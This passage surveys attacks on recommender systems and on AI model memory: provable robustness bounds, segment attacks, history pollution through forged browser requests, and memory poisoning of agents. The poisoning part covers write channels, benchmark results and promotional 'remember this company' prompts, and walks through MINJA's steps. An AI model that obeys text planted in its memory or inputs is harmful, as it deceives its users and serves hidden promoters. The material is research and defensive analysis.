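PORE, the system that Jia and colleagues designed, works with any recommendation algorithm, including the ones that are easy to attack. It relies on the fact that a small random group of users probably contains few fake ones, or none. It works like this:

1. Draw a random group of users and train a recommender on their ratings alone.
2. Let this recommender name its top choice for each user in the group.
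3. Repeat this many times with new random groups.
4. Count the votes for each item and recommend the $N$ items with the most.

A fake user can affect only the recommenders whose groups include that user. Jia and colleagues call a system $(e,r)$-provably robust for Alice if at least $r$ of her $N$ recommendations stay on the list when an attacker adds at most $e$ fake users. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows all the ratings and the algorithm, and each fake user rates every item in the catalog.

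To calculate $r$, the operator assumes that every recommender with a fake user in its group votes exactly as the attacker wishes. Suppose the operator uses groups of 200 from the 943 users in the smaller MovieLens data set, and the attacker adds five fake users. Of the recommenders whose groups include Alice, 30.7% have no fake users and 69.3% have at least one. If three films split the votes from groups without fake users equally, each gets 10.2% of the total. To leave only two of Alice's original films on a list of ten, the attacker has to lift eight other films above the weakest of these three. Splitting the attacker's 69.3% among eight films gives each only 8.7%, so the three films stay.

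If the clean votes were instead split among four films, each would have 7.7%. The attacker would need to raise only seven other films, which would each get 9.9% and could displace one of the four. So in this case the guarantee can cover at most three films. The table shows this upper limit for other numbers of fake users. It uses lists of ten and groups of 200, the default settings Jia and colleagues used for this data set.

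| Fake users | Alice's recommenders without a fake user | Most recommendations the guarantee can cover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.9% | 8 of 10 |
| 2 | 62.3% | 6 of 10 |
| 5 | 30.7% | 3 of 10 |
| 10 | 9.5% | 1 of 10 |
| 11 | 7.5% | 0 of 10 |

These are best cases, which require the clean votes to be divided as favorably as possible, so the guarantee will be weaker for most users. In the larger MovieLens set, with 6,040 users and groups of 500, the limit is four films with ten fake users and reaches zero before there are 30, or half a percent of all users.

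With smaller groups, the guarantee holds against more fake users, because fewer groups contain one. But each recommender then learns from fewer people, and the guarantee is weaker when there are only one or two fakes. Jia and colleagues measured certified precision, the share of recommendations guaranteed to be films that the user had rated in data withheld from the recommender. PORE did much better than an older voting guarantee designed for classifiers. On a set of ten million ratings, a single fake user reduced the older guarantee to zero.

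The protection reduced accuracy only slightly. The table shows the share of the top ten recommendations that were among a user's withheld films, without an attack. For these tests, Jia and colleagues used somewhat larger groups, of 300 and 1,000 users. BPR (Bayesian Personalized Ranking) learns to rank the items people chose above the ones they didn't.

| Data | Algorithm | One recommender trained on everyone | PORE |
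|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, 943 users | Item-item | 33.1% | 33.3% |
| MovieLens, 943 users | BPR | 35.0% | 35.2% |
| MovieLens, 6,040 users | Item-item | 27.0% | 26.3% |
| MovieLens, 6,040 users | BPR | 32.4% | 36.3% |

The main drawback is the amount of computing required. The certified results relied on 100,000 recommenders for each of these data sets. Far fewer are enough for good recommendations, but the operator estimates the votes from a random sample of all possible groups, and a small sample makes the estimates too uncertain for a strong guarantee. For the set of ten million ratings, Jia and colleagues trained only 1,000 recommenders because each one took longer to train.

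The guarantee could be stronger if it didn't have to allow for such extreme attackers. A fake user who rates all 1,682 films in the smaller data set adds ratings equal to 1.7% of all the real ones, and a detector would easily find that account. Jia and colleagues suggest calculating a tighter limit for fake users who rate no more than a set number of items.

### One promoted item can still get through

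A seller like Eve wants people to see one book, not to spoil everyone's recommendations. She could succeed even when all three guarantees hold.

The influence limiter restricts the total harm an account can do, but Eve can choose which predictions to distort. Her accounts could give Alice useful ratings of other books for months, then use all the influence they have earned to promote Eve's book. To raise Alice's prediction for it by 2 stars, they would first have to improve her other predictions by a total of about 2 stars, minus their starting allowances. Alice would be no worse off overall, and Eve might consider a sale worth the effort. Resnick and Sami chose to limit net damage because a strict limit for each item would prevent good raters from gaining influence over time.

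Yan and Van Roy acknowledge that their bound doesn't cover individual products. They chose an average because the system has no information about how many attackers there are or what they want. Their Netflix test, in which the attacker promoted half of the films, suits this measure much better than a normal push attack would.

A segment attack can have a small effect on recommendations on average but a large effect on one group of users. Suppose a linear recommender has 1,000 honest profiles, including 50 from fantasy fans with nearly identical tastes, and only ten of those fans like Eve's book. Eve adds 100 profiles that copy the fans' ratings of everything else but rate her book highly. Once Alice's ratings show that she is a fantasy fan, the system relies on 150 profiles like hers, 110 of which rate the book highly. The predicted chance that she will like it rises from 20% to 73%.

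Alice's long history doesn't protect her, because the system uses it to choose which profiles to rely on, and the fake profiles have predicted all her ratings correctly. They will be wrong only about the book. Even so, the total distortion over all predictions, averaged over all honest users, is about 0.07, which is within the bound of 0.095. The average is this low because most of those users aren't fantasy fans and the attack hardly affects them.

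PORE's guarantee covers each user separately, so it doesn't hide harm to a small group. But if only $r$ of $N$ recommendations are certain to survive, the attacker may be able to replace the other $N-r$, and Eve needs to replace only one. With one fake user among the 943 MovieLens users, 21.1% of Alice's recommenders have the fake user in their group. If they all voted for the same film, at most three others could have more votes, so the film would be fourth or higher on her list. Real attackers may not have that much control. But a group of 200 people may include only one or two who have rated an obscure film, so a fake user could strongly influence its ratings in that group.

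Jia and colleagues designed PORE to defend against attacks that try to make recommendations worse in general. They left push attacks to future work but proposed a different guarantee for them, an upper limit on how many real users see the promoted item.

Voting could in principle keep a promoted item off Alice's list completely, but only if the groups were small enough. The weakest item on a list of ten can have at most a tenth of the clean votes, so to be sure of protecting its place, the operator would have to keep the attacker's share of all votes below one eleventh. If 1% of accounts were fake, each recommender could learn from only about ten people, however large the service, and collaborative filtering would have very little data. If a service with 100 million users had only ten fake accounts, each recommender could learn from more than 900,000 people.

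## What happens when an outsider writes into one person's own history?

Both the influence limiter and Yan and Van Roy's linear recommenders protect Alice by checking other people's profiles against her own ratings, so both depend on her history being genuine. Eve can use history pollution to plant false activity in Alice's record without creating any fake accounts.

Xing, Meng and colleagues (2013), in *Take This Personally*, tested this attack on YouTube, Google search and Amazon. When Alice clicks on a video, her browser sends YouTube a request along with a cookie, a small piece of data that identifies her account. Eve's page, on an unrelated site, can make Alice's browser send a similar request without a click, and the browser attaches the cookie as usual. Security researchers call this cross-site request forgery. Alice only has to open Eve's page while she is logged in to YouTube. On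 some services, which use cookies to track people who aren't logged in, she doesn't need an account.

### Videos that nobody watched

At the time, YouTube showed 20 to 40 suggestions beside each video and based two of them on the account's viewing history. It favored videos that other people tended to watch along with those in the history. So to promote a video, Xing and colleagues filled the victim's history with videos related to it. YouTube recorded views separately from the video stream, so it could log a long view of a video that had never played.

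They first tested the attack on fresh accounts, using 100 channels chosen at random from the 2,000 with the most subscribers. After polluting an account's history to promote one channel, they opened 114 ordinary videos and checked the suggestions. The promoted channel's videos took both personalized places all 114 times, and this held for all 100 channels. The attack also worked for a new channel with two of the researchers' own short videos, after volunteers had watched the two in sequence fewer than 70 times.

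Xing and colleagues then recruited 22 volunteers with long viewing histories and promoted a channel whose videos averaged about 2,000 views. Fourteen (64%) saw one of the channel's videos beside each of the three videos they watched next. The researchers didn't measure how long the effect lasted, but they expected it to persist for some time because YouTube was still basing suggestions on videos the volunteers had watched two weeks earlier.

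### Search results, for ten minutes or longer

Google used a person's recent searches to interpret the next one. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017), which reports tests from 2012 and 2013, gives the example of a user who searched for "test" and then "touring" and got results about the Turing test.

Xing and colleagues used this attack to try to promote 2,136 web pages, mostly by having the browser search for a phrase or two that described the page but not its competitors. Of the 846 pages already among the first ten results, 44% moved up. Of the 1,290 on the second or third page of results, 28% reached the first page. The attack worked better on lower-ranked results: 63% of pages ranked tenth moved up, but only 1% of those ranked second did. The effect ended after ten minutes or four searches, whichever came first.

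To make the effect last longer, they entered 25 related searches and counted a success only if the page kept its higher position through 20 unrelated searches. This worked for 17% of pages that started among the first ten results and for less than 1% of those that started lower. Of 100 successes sampled, 72 were still in place after 60 more searches.

Two studies give some reason to doubt the lasting effect. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* also found that one search influenced the next for about ten minutes, but it found no longer-lasting influence. Its test accounts built up search histories for 30 days, and some clicked on links to the same news site up to 24 times a day. Their results stayed almost the same as those of accounts without such histories. In a smaller test, *Domain-specific queries and Web search personalization* (2015), accounts with different search histories got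 different results for only 4 of 38 queries.

These tests used broader searches than Xing and colleagues did, which may explain part of the disagreement. But Xing and colleagues tried up to 25 sets of searches for each page and kept the most effective one, so some of their successes may have been random changes in Google's ranking.

### Amazon's short memory

Amazon's home page had four lists based on products the visitor had recently viewed and one based on the latest search. It kept this information in the visitor's browser, so the attack worked on people who weren't logged in. Xing and colleagues tried to promote the 100 bestselling products in each of 32 categories and succeeded about 78% of the time. They did much worse with gift cards (5%), partly because Amazon promoted its own. Obscure products were also harder to promote because Amazon had fewer links between them and other products.

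The visitor's older history gave no protection, because Amazon ignored it when making these lists. But their next search would replace the planted one.

### Making a visitor more valuable to advertisers

Meng, Xing and colleagues (2014), in *Your Online Interests*, looked for a way to make money from history pollution. Websites earn more from showing ads to visitors with particular interests, because advertisers pay extra to reach them. A dishonest website owner can invisibly load other companies' pages in a visitor's browser to make the visitor seem to have those interests. The advertisers then overpay for someone who doesn't want their product.

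The attack works on two kinds of advertising. In re-marketing, a company pays to show ads to people who have visited its own site, such as someone who asked for an insurance quote and left without buying. In behavioral targeting, an ad exchange infers a person's general interests, such as cars or health, from the many pages they visit.

To avoid misleading real people, Meng and colleagues used automated browsers to replay a week of browsing by 619 users. They made two copies of each user's profile, polluted one copy once, and used both to visit a test website every hour for 50 hours. The site carried ads from DoubleClick, Google's ad exchange.

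Without planted visits, about 2% of the ads came from the re-marketing campaigns. A single planted visit to one advertiser raised this share to 56% on average and 74% at most. Planted visits to five advertisers raised the average to 88%. Behavioral targeting was harder to influence. The share of ads in the chosen category rose by at most 12 percentage points, for shopping, but the effect lasted for all 50 hours.

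The researchers then estimated what the attack would earn on 19 real websites, using Google's published price index for different types of ads. Behavioral pollution raised revenue by 2% on average, re-marketing pollution by 30%, and both together by 34%. Meng and colleagues' headline figure of "as much as 33%" is therefore an average across sites. With both methods, revenue roughly doubled on the sports site Bleacher Report but hardly changed on *The New Yorker*'s site.

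### Why the usual defenses failed

Fake-profile detectors look for accounts that don't behave like real people. In this attack, the account belongs to a real person and may contain years of real activity, and each false entry is an ordinary search or page view. The victim is unlikely to notice because the extra pages load out of sight, though an observant Amazon customer might have, since Amazon labeled its lists with the activity behind them.

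Browsers didn't stop the attack either. They prevent one site from reading another site's data, but Eve doesn't need to read anything. Companies also wanted to record what people did on other websites. Google logged searches entered there, and advertisers put DoubleClick's tracking code on their own pages. A service can block forged requests by accepting only those that carry a secret code issued by its own pages. But this would also block much of the genuine outside activity the company wants to collect, so Xing and colleagues describe a tradeoff between security and personalization.

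Other measures would have helped somewhat. YouTube could have ignored supposedly long viewings that its records showed had lasted only a few seconds. Google already blocked accounts from searching much faster than 50 times a minute. Websites can refuse to load invisibly inside other sites, but only about 5% of the popular sites that Meng and colleagues checked did so. An ad exchange could also wait before acting on a new visit, but this would make re-marketing less useful to honest advertisers, who want to reach people while they are still interested.

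### What later tests found

In *Understanding the Manipulation on Recommender Systems through Web Injection* (2019), Zhang, Xiao and colleagues consider forged requests hard to carry out in practice. They studied an attacker who controls a Wi-Fi hotspot or router and alters unencrypted web pages on their way to the visitor, making the pages open videos or products in the background. Encrypting web pages largely prevents this, but the researchers noted that many sites still didn't encrypt theirs.

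They also compared the effort needed to change one person's recommendations with the effort needed to change everyone's. For a week or two, they repeatedly opened pairs of items together so that each service would link them. The table shows how often one item then appeared among the suggestions beside the other. 360 App Market is a Chinese app store, and Taobao is a Chinese shopping site.

| Service | Anonymous visits: suggestions for everyone | Logged-in visits: suggestions for those accounts |
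|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 7% | 68% |
| 360 App Market | 82% | 88% |
| Taobao | 30% | 44% |
| Yelp | 0% | 4% |

On YouTube, it was almost ten times as easy to change the suggestions for the accounts that had made the visits. The advantage was much smaller on the other sites, and Yelp resisted both attacks. Taobao's home page also resisted a separate attempt to pollute one user's history, because Taobao used the space for products it wanted to promote.

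Browsers have since made it harder for outside activity to reach a person's profile. Safari and Firefox, for example, prevent tracking across sites (Zhang, Askari and colleagues, 2022, *A Utility-Preserving Obfuscation Approach for YouTube Recommendations*). But false activity that gets through can still become part of a profile. *HARPO* (Zhang, Psounis and colleagues, 2021) tested a privacy program that mixes fake page visits into its user's browsing. More than 40% of the interests that trackers inferred were wrong, and advertisers' bids rose sixfold.

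Polluted histories could also affect other people, since many recommenders learn from everyone's activity. In *Potent but Stealthy*, Su, Nan and colleagues (2025) designed an attack that replaces a few entries in real users' histories to promote an item to users in general. They argue that this is more practical than creating many fake accounts. However, replacing existing entries requires more access than adding a few page visits.

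### How far does genuine activity dilute false activity?

A few false entries should matter less in a long history than in a short one. The results from Xing and colleagues support this only in part:

| Service | Fresh accounts | Accounts with long histories |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Worked for all 100 channels | Worked on 14 of 22 volunteers |
| Google, short-term | Worked for 729 of 2,136 pages | 97% of those successes still worked |
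| Google, lasting | Worked for 931 of 15,979 pages | 78% of those successes still worked |

The lower rows overstate the dilution somewhat because the researchers retested only attacks that had already succeeded. Any that had succeeded by luck would probably fail the second time, however long the history was.

Ten of the volunteers let the researchers examine their YouTube histories, which ranged from a few hundred videos to tens of thousands. Longer histories were generally harder to pollute, but there were clear exceptions. One account with almost 3,500 videos showed the promoted channel nearly 80% of the time. If YouTube had weighted every video equally, 15 false ones would have made up only 0.4% of that history.

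Part of the explanation may be that services give more weight to recent activity. Suppose a video's weight halves with every 20 videos watched after it. Right after an attack, fifteen false videos then carry about 41% of the total weight, whether the person has watched 100 genuine videos or 3,500. After 60 more genuine videos, their share falls to 5%. In such a system, what the person watches after the attack protects them more than a long history before it.

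The promoted videos also had to compete with the videos YouTube would otherwise have suggested. The attack worked less well on people who usually got suggestions for longer and more popular videos. The account with 3,500 videos usually got suggestions for short videos, which were apparently easier to displace.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues made a more direct comparison with nine YouTube accounts. They deleted the viewing histories of five, kept those of the other four, and then polluted all nine. The attack promoted far more videos on the accounts whose histories had been deleted. The sample is small, but the result agrees with the general trend among the volunteers.

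How much a person's real history dilutes a false entry also depends on whether the service combines many entries or acts on one. Behavioral targeting combines evidence from many pages, and pollution changed it only modestly. Re-marketing can respond to a single visit, so the rest of the person's history doesn't weaken the false signal. An assistant that bases an answer on one retrieved memory may be vulnerable in the same way.

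Newer recommenders also use the order of a person's activity, which can give one entry a large influence. In *Defending Substitution-Based Profile Pollution Attacks on Sequential Recommenders*, Yue, Zeng and colleagues (2022) replaced one or two entries in each person's history and measured how well four such systems still predicted the person's next choice. One replacement reduced accuracy by 37.5% for beauty products, where the average history had nine entries, but by only 9.5% for music from Last.fm, where the systems used up to 50 entries.

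A longer history appears to dilute the attacker's changes, except in the film data. Those systems used up to 200 entries per person, and replacing just two reduced accuracy by about 73%. The attacker had full access to the recommender and replaced the entries that most affected its prediction. Training the systems on deliberately altered histories reduced the damage by about a third on average.

Hiding a person's real interests takes much more false activity than adding one interest. In the YouTube study by Zhang, Askari and colleagues, users polluted their own histories to protect their privacy. When 70% of the videos were fake, the mix of recommended topics differed from the original 93% as much as a random stranger's would. A victim may also have trouble undoing the damage, because deleting a video from the history didn't delete the interests YouTube had inferred from it.

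## How do false preferences enter an assistant's memory?

YouTube, Google and Amazon logged planted views and searches more or less as they arrived. An assistant's memory software selects what to keep and usually rewrites it, so a false preference on a web page may never be stored, or may lose its intended meaning when rewritten. For the attack to work, a stored preference must also be retrieved in a later conversation and change what the assistant does.

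### Written, retrieved and used

*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures these steps separately. The attacker can only publish text where an assistant might read it, such as on a web page or in a product review. Suppose Eve wants Alice's assistant to recommend her book. Writing succeeds if the assistant stores something that still favors the book. Retrieval succeeds if the software looks up a memory derived from Eve's text when Alice later asks for something to read. Utilization succeeds if the assistant then recommends the book.

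A success rate can be misleading unless it is clear which steps it covers. Suppose an assistant stores 60% of false preferences, retrieves 80% of those it stored, and acts on 50% of those it retrieved. Then 24% of the attempts work. A researcher who inspected only the memory would report 60%, and one who inserted the false entries by hand would report 40%.

The steps also interfere with one another. Attackers often add words related to the expected question so that the software will find the memory more easily. In tests of four earlier attacks on four open-source memory systems, this reduced the success rate of writing to memory from 59.4% to 47.3%. The writing step also made retrieval less likely. When Zang and colleagues put the attacker's original text straight into memory, the software retrieved it 93.1% of the time, compared with 77.9% when the software first processed the text in the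 usual way.

The next table shows results for some of the attacks they tested, averaged across 12 combinations of agent software and memory system. Each memory also held 1,000 genuine entries, including the correct answers to the test questions. They tuned their own attack, PipePoison, for all three steps together.

| Attack | Written | Retrieved | Used |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZombieAgent | 23.1% | 61.4% | 18.7% |
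| Sleeper | 40.6% | 80.5% | 35.7% |
| MINJA | 58.3% | 87.6% | 48.2% |
| MemMorph | 63.0% | 85.8% | 54.3% |
| PipePoison | 76.1% | 94.2% | 73.4% |

Without an attack, the assistants did what the attacker wanted in only 0.35% of cases, so the false memories explain almost all of the figures in the last column.

The retrieval rate can exceed the writing rate because retrieval counts any memory derived from the attacker's text, even one that has lost the attacker's message. Only 58.3% of MINJA's attempts left a memory that still carried the message, so at least 29 points of its 39-point gap between retrieval and use came from retrieved memories with nothing harmful left in them. Zang and colleagues cite MINJA's figures as evidence that an assistant may retrieve a memory without using it, but most of the gap arose before retrieval.

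### Four write channels

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four write channels, or routes by which text becomes a stored memory.

The simplest way for a false preference to enter an assistant's memory is through a direct command to remember it. Users give such commands legitimately, and the assistant follows them without judging whether the information is worth keeping. But a language model receives the user's request and any web page it reads as one continuous text, so it can mistake a command on the page for one from the user.

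Many assistants also have a standing rule, written by the developer, to save whatever seems relevant or important. An attacker can exploit this rule without giving any command, because the assistant may save a plausible statement about the user or the world if the model classifies it as relevant or important.

Automatic summarizing is the third channel. When a session ends or grows too long, the software summarizes it and saves the summary. The instructions for summarizing often don't distinguish what the user wrote from what a web page contained. Summaries also tend to emphasize repeated claims, so an attacker can make a claim seem important by stating it several times in different words. Unlike a shiller's fake ratings, the repetitions can all come from one document.

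Finally, after completing an unfamiliar task, some agents write down the steps as a procedure to follow next time. If an outsider's text caused the agent to take an extra step, that step can become part of the procedure. Some agents also revise their procedures after each use and treat every step that ran without an error as confirmed.

An assistant that refused all outside commands to remember things could therefore still be attacked through the other three channels. For example, the background process that now writes ChatGPT's memories from past chats is more like automatic summarizing than a command.

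### What MPBench measured

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 test cases, and ran it on two open-source agents, OpenClaw and HERMES. Both agents can handle a user's email, files and calendar, and both used the language model GPT-OSS-120B. In each test, the agent did an ordinary task that involved reading the attacker's text. Another language model then checked whether the agent's memory contained the attacker's message. In a new session, the researchers made a related request and checked whether the message influenced the response.

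The average attack success rate was 50.46%, but Dash and colleagues count an attack as successful once the message is in memory. The stored message influenced the later session in 41.05% of cases, and this average includes only cases where writing had succeeded. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack gives the share of all attempts that succeeded from beginning to end:

| Channel | Attack | OpenClaw: written | OpenClaw: written and used | HERMES: written | HERMES: written and used |
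|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command | Takes effect at once | 18% | 8% | 43% | 37% |
| Direct command | Waits for the user to agree to something | 68% | 9% | 76% | 71% |
| Standing rule | False fact | 8% | 0.5% | 65% | 27% |
| Standing rule | False record of a past success | 32% | 4% | 73% | 26% |
| Automatic summary | Repeated claim | 45% | 5% | 85% | 60% |
| Reusable procedure | Extra step | – | – | 58% | 36% |
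| Average | | 34% | 5% | 67% | 43% |

OpenClaw doesn't have the last channel. HERMES stored about twice as many of the attacker's messages as OpenClaw, but was about eight times as likely to store one and then act on it.

Dash and colleagues attribute this to two design choices. HERMES saves information more readily than OpenClaw, partly because it condenses its memory after only 2,200 characters. It also loads its saved memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the model starts a search. They conclude that agents that save and retrieve information more freely are easier to poison. The same features help agents with long tasks, so developers can't simply turn them off.

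The explanation is plausible, but comparing two programs can't prove it, since OpenClaw and HERMES differ in other ways too. A better test would change one setting at a time in the same agent. The researchers also simplified email, Slack and web browsing by placing the text next to the user's request, labeled as untrusted, instead of letting the agent fetch it. The rates could be higher or lower in real use.

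### Companies that wanted assistants to remember them

Early researchers of shilling attacks had few real cases to cite, but many attempts to poison assistants' memory for commercial promotion have already been documented. In February 2026, Microsoft reported more than 50 different promotional prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. Its researchers found them over a 60-day period in links that people received by email.

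The links were often buttons that offered to summarize an article with AI. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asked for a summary, but it also told the assistant to remember the company as a source to trust or recommend. Some prompts also included whole passages of advertising for the assistant to remember, with lists of product features.

This is a direct command placed where the user's own words normally go. An assistant that ignores every instruction it finds on web pages could still obey it. Dash and colleagues excluded attackers who can send messages as the user, so in this respect real marketers could do more than the attackers in MPBench.

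Microsoft found that the prompts all came from real businesses, including health and financial services and a security company, rather than from hackers or scammers. Many of these businesses' websites have comment sections, and Microsoft warns that an assistant that has learned to trust a site may also trust comments strangers leave there.

The count is evidence that companies tried to influence assistants, but it doesn't measure how many people clicked, how often an assistant saved the message, or whether any later recommendation changed. Microsoft says only that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. Its researchers examined links in email, so the count also doesn't measure how common such buttons are on the web. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* refers to over 50 companies, apparently mistaking the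 number of prompts for the number of companies.

Microsoft says its Copilot assistant now blocks known patterns of prompt injection, separates users' instructions from outside content, and lets users inspect and delete saved memories. In several cases, its researchers could no longer reproduce previously reported behavior. That suggests progress against known methods, but providers don't expect a permanent fix. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that prompt injection through outside content is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on".

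*AI Recommendation Poisoning*, by the web security company Reflectiz, describes more cases of this practice, with instructions hidden behind "Ask AI" buttons on marketing pages and on pages comparing a company with its competitors. It reports that clicking a button could run the instructions without asking for confirmation if the user was logged in to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok.

Google searched for prompt injections of all kinds in Common Crawl, a public archive that captures two to three billion web pages a month but leaves out most social media. The search found pranks, attempts at search engine optimization and some malicious attacks, according to SecurityWeek. Malicious attacks grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but most of the injections were simple, according to Google's account in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing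 the Web*. These figures don't include a count of injections aimed at memory.

### Cheaper than shilling, one person at a time

The motive is the same as in a push attack. The blog post *CiteMET AI share buttons growth hack for LLMs* invites website owners to "make your content the thing these AIs remember" and presents the buttons as a new way for readers to share articles.

Planting false preferences in an assistant's memory can take much less work than attacking a recommender system with fake profiles. Lam and Riedl's 100 fake users had to enter about 340,000 ratings. According to The Decoder's *Some summarize with AI buttons are secretly injecting ads*, a website owner can install CiteMET, a free package of ready-made code, or use a tool that generates the link with one click. Neither requires fake accounts or any knowledge of other people's preferences.

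But a button reaches fewer people than shilling does, because it affects only those who click it and whose assistant saves the message. These people may be unusually valuable to the attacker, though. Someone who wants a summary of an article about invoicing software may be about to buy some, so the button can reach likely buyers, much as a segment attack does.

The attacker is also easier to identify than whoever is behind a fake profile, because a promotional prompt has to name the company it promotes. This may deter well-known brands, though it evidently didn't deter these 31 companies.

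### When the effect is an omission

An assistant with a planted preference can leave out something important, such as a warning, without saying anything false. This is harder to notice than a changed recommendation, which is fairly easy to spot if someone compares it with what the assistant would otherwise have said. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 100 scenarios in which people need information for decisions about matters such as health, money or safety.

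In some scenarios, the best choice depended on the user's own values. With neutral memories, two of the models never chose for the user without explaining the trade-off. After a preference was planted, they chose without explaining it in 80% to 95% of their answers. A test that checks only for false claims or a promoted brand would miss this effect, so testing whether an assistant used a false memory also requires checking what its answer leaves out.

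### One entry, many sessions

A poisoned memory can affect many later conversations, but most tests check only one. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed agents through 155 series of office, travel, banking and Slack tasks, with up to 60 sessions in each. The researchers inserted the attacker's text only once, in something the agent read during its first task. They repeated this with five memory systems.

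They measured the share of later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted and the share of runs in which it did so at least once. The table shows both measures for attack texts that they had not tuned to a particular memory system. The long histories contained about 50 earlier conversations, or roughly 500 messages.

| Memory system | No history: later tasks affected | No history: runs affected | Long history: later tasks affected | Long history: runs affected |
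|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21.0% | 45.7% | 4.7% | 31.5% |
| Memora | 20.4% | 38.7% | 5.3% | 45.2% |
| Letta | 15.3% | 16.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mem0 | 7.9% | 14.5% | 2.6% | 21.8% |
| Graphiti | 7.8% | 24.7% | 1.5% | 12.9% |

The runs with long histories also had more tasks, drawn from all four areas instead of one, so the history explains only part of the difference. But the attacker's text still affected fewer tasks in every system than it did in similar mixed runs without a history.

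With Memora, the share of affected tasks fell by three quarters while the share of affected runs rose. This is possible because a longer run gives the attack more chances. If each of 20 tasks had an independent 5% chance of going wrong, 64% of runs would go wrong at least once. The actual share was lower, probably because failures clustered in certain runs. A small risk in each conversation can therefore become a large one over months of use.

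A false entry can also spread, because if the agent acts on it, the software may save a record of that session that repeats the false content. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues call this propagation, as distinct from the persistence of the original entry. Before they tuned the false text to each system, between 18% and 40% of the later tasks in which the software retrieved the false content involved at least one of these newer entries, depending on the system. After tuning, the average rose from 28% to 50%. A shiller has to create each additional fake profile, whereas the victim's own software makes these copies. Several matching memories may also look like an established habit, which could make the agent more likely to follow them.

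But spreading didn't usually make the attack stronger over time. In the mixed runs without a history, every system except Letta had a smaller share of affected tasks after more than 30 sessions than in the first ten. Letta stayed at about 15%, which fits its design of keeping a small core memory in context in every session.

The same design may explain why Letta resisted the attack completely after a long history. An entry has to get into the core memory to have a lasting effect, and the genuine memories already there may influence what the software adds. A false entry in core memory is dangerous because it is always in view, but it may be harder to add one when the user is established.

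Storage alone did not reliably predict the outcome. Graphiti stored some form of the attacker's text in 98% of runs but retrieved it in only 33% of later tasks. It keeps full records of each session but looks up short facts about how people and things are related. In one run the researchers inspected, those facts left out the attacker's message. Mem0 stored the text in only 61% of runs, possibly because it extracts individual facts and discards the rest.

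A long history gives less protection when the attacker can predict the user's question. Zang and colleagues increased the number of genuine memories from 100 to 3,000, and PipePoison still succeeded in 59% to 69% of cases. The software retrieved only the five memories that seemed most relevant, so thousands of unrelated ones hardly mattered. When it retrieved one memory instead of five, success fell to between 34% and 39%. Success also depended on what the assistant read alongside the attacker's text, falling from over 70% to about 50% when it had ten items in front of it instead of one.

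### An agent that likes posts for its owner

Some people let an AI agent manage their social media accounts. If the agent likes a post, the platform may treat the like as the owner's preference and show similar posts. The agent then chooses its next likes from a feed its earlier likes shaped. *The Like Trap* (Xing, He and Li, 2026) shows how an attacker could steer this loop toward posts that have little to do with the owner's interests.

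They used a simulated platform that scores each post $p$ for user $u$ like this:

$$\text{score}=s(p,u)\left(1+\frac{1}{5}\sum_q s(p,q)\right)$$

Here $s(p,u)$ measures how similar the post is to the user's profile, and the sum covers the post's similarity to each of the last five posts $q$ the account liked. Suppose an ordinary post has a similarity of 0.80 to the profile and an attacker's post has 0.70. If the recent likes have an average similarity of 0.60 to the ordinary post and 0.95 to the attacker's, the scores are 1.28 and 1.37. The attacker's post ranks higher, even though it matches the profile less well.

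The attacker prepares a chain of posts in five stages. The first-stage posts closely match the owner's profile, and each later stage moves further from it while staying close to the stage before. Once the agent has liked some posts from one stage, the platform starts to favor posts from the next. The attacker publishes all the posts at once and needs no fake users.

Xing, He and Li tested this with 50 user profiles and six language models. They added 200 attack posts to 2,000 ordinary ones and showed each agent 400 feeds of ten posts. Posts from the last stage first filled half of a feed after an average of 179 to 247 rounds, depending on the model. The loop worked even with GPT-5.4-nano and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which liked the attack posts about as often as ordinary ones.

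In these tests the platform stored the likes, and the agent had no memory of earlier rounds. The researchers also tested OpenClaw, restarting it before every round, and attack posts again took up a large part of the feed. Restarting an agent or clearing its memory therefore doesn't break the loop. The result resembles history pollution, except that the owner's own agent enters the false preferences, without anyone forging a request.

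Several features of the simulation favored the attacker, who knew the owner's profile and had written 9% of all the posts. The platform ignored popularity and recency, and it had no other users to influence the feed. It also removed posts that the agent had already liked, which gradually used up the ordinary posts that matched the profile best. This may be why posts from the last stage still reached 40 of the 50 users when the researchers left out the earlier stages, compared with all 50 when they ran the full chain.

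The later stages reached the feed sooner when the platform gave more weight to past likes. They arrived slightly later when it based the score on the last 10 or 20 likes instead of five, because likes from the early stages stayed in the record longer and kept raising the scores of similar posts.

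## When can one user's data change another user's assistant?

Some assistants pool what people supply, so one person's false data can affect other users, as it does in a recommender. These assistants may keep one memory for many users, train on users' votes, or borrow from the histories of people with similar tastes. When an assistant keeps a private memory for each user, a false memory misleads only that user, so an attacker has to reach each victim separately.

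### An agent that learns from everyone's requests

In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested agents that keep one memory bank for all users. Each record pairs a past request with the reasoning the agent followed. When a new request arrives, the software finds the three to five records with the most similar requests and gives them to the model as examples to imitate. This works much like the user-user neighbor method, except that the neighbors are requests instead of people.

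Their attack, called MINJA, requires no access to the memory bank. The attacker is an ordinary user who types requests. Suppose Eve sells toothbrushes and wants a shopping agent to choose hers whenever someone asks for a rival's:

1. Eve asks for the rival's toothbrush and adds a note that it is unavailable and that the agent should get hers instead.
2. The agent follows the note, and the software stores her request together with the agent's reasoning.
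3. Eve repeats the request with part of the note removed. The agent now has its own earlier reasoning among its examples and copies it.
4. After several rounds, nothing is left of the note. The newest record pairs an ordinary request for the rival's toothbrush with reasoning that leads to Eve's.
5. Another customer asks for the rival's toothbrush. The software retrieves Eve's records, and the agent chooses her product.

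The shopping agent stored only requests whose results had satisfied the user. This offers little protection here, because Eve judges her own requests.

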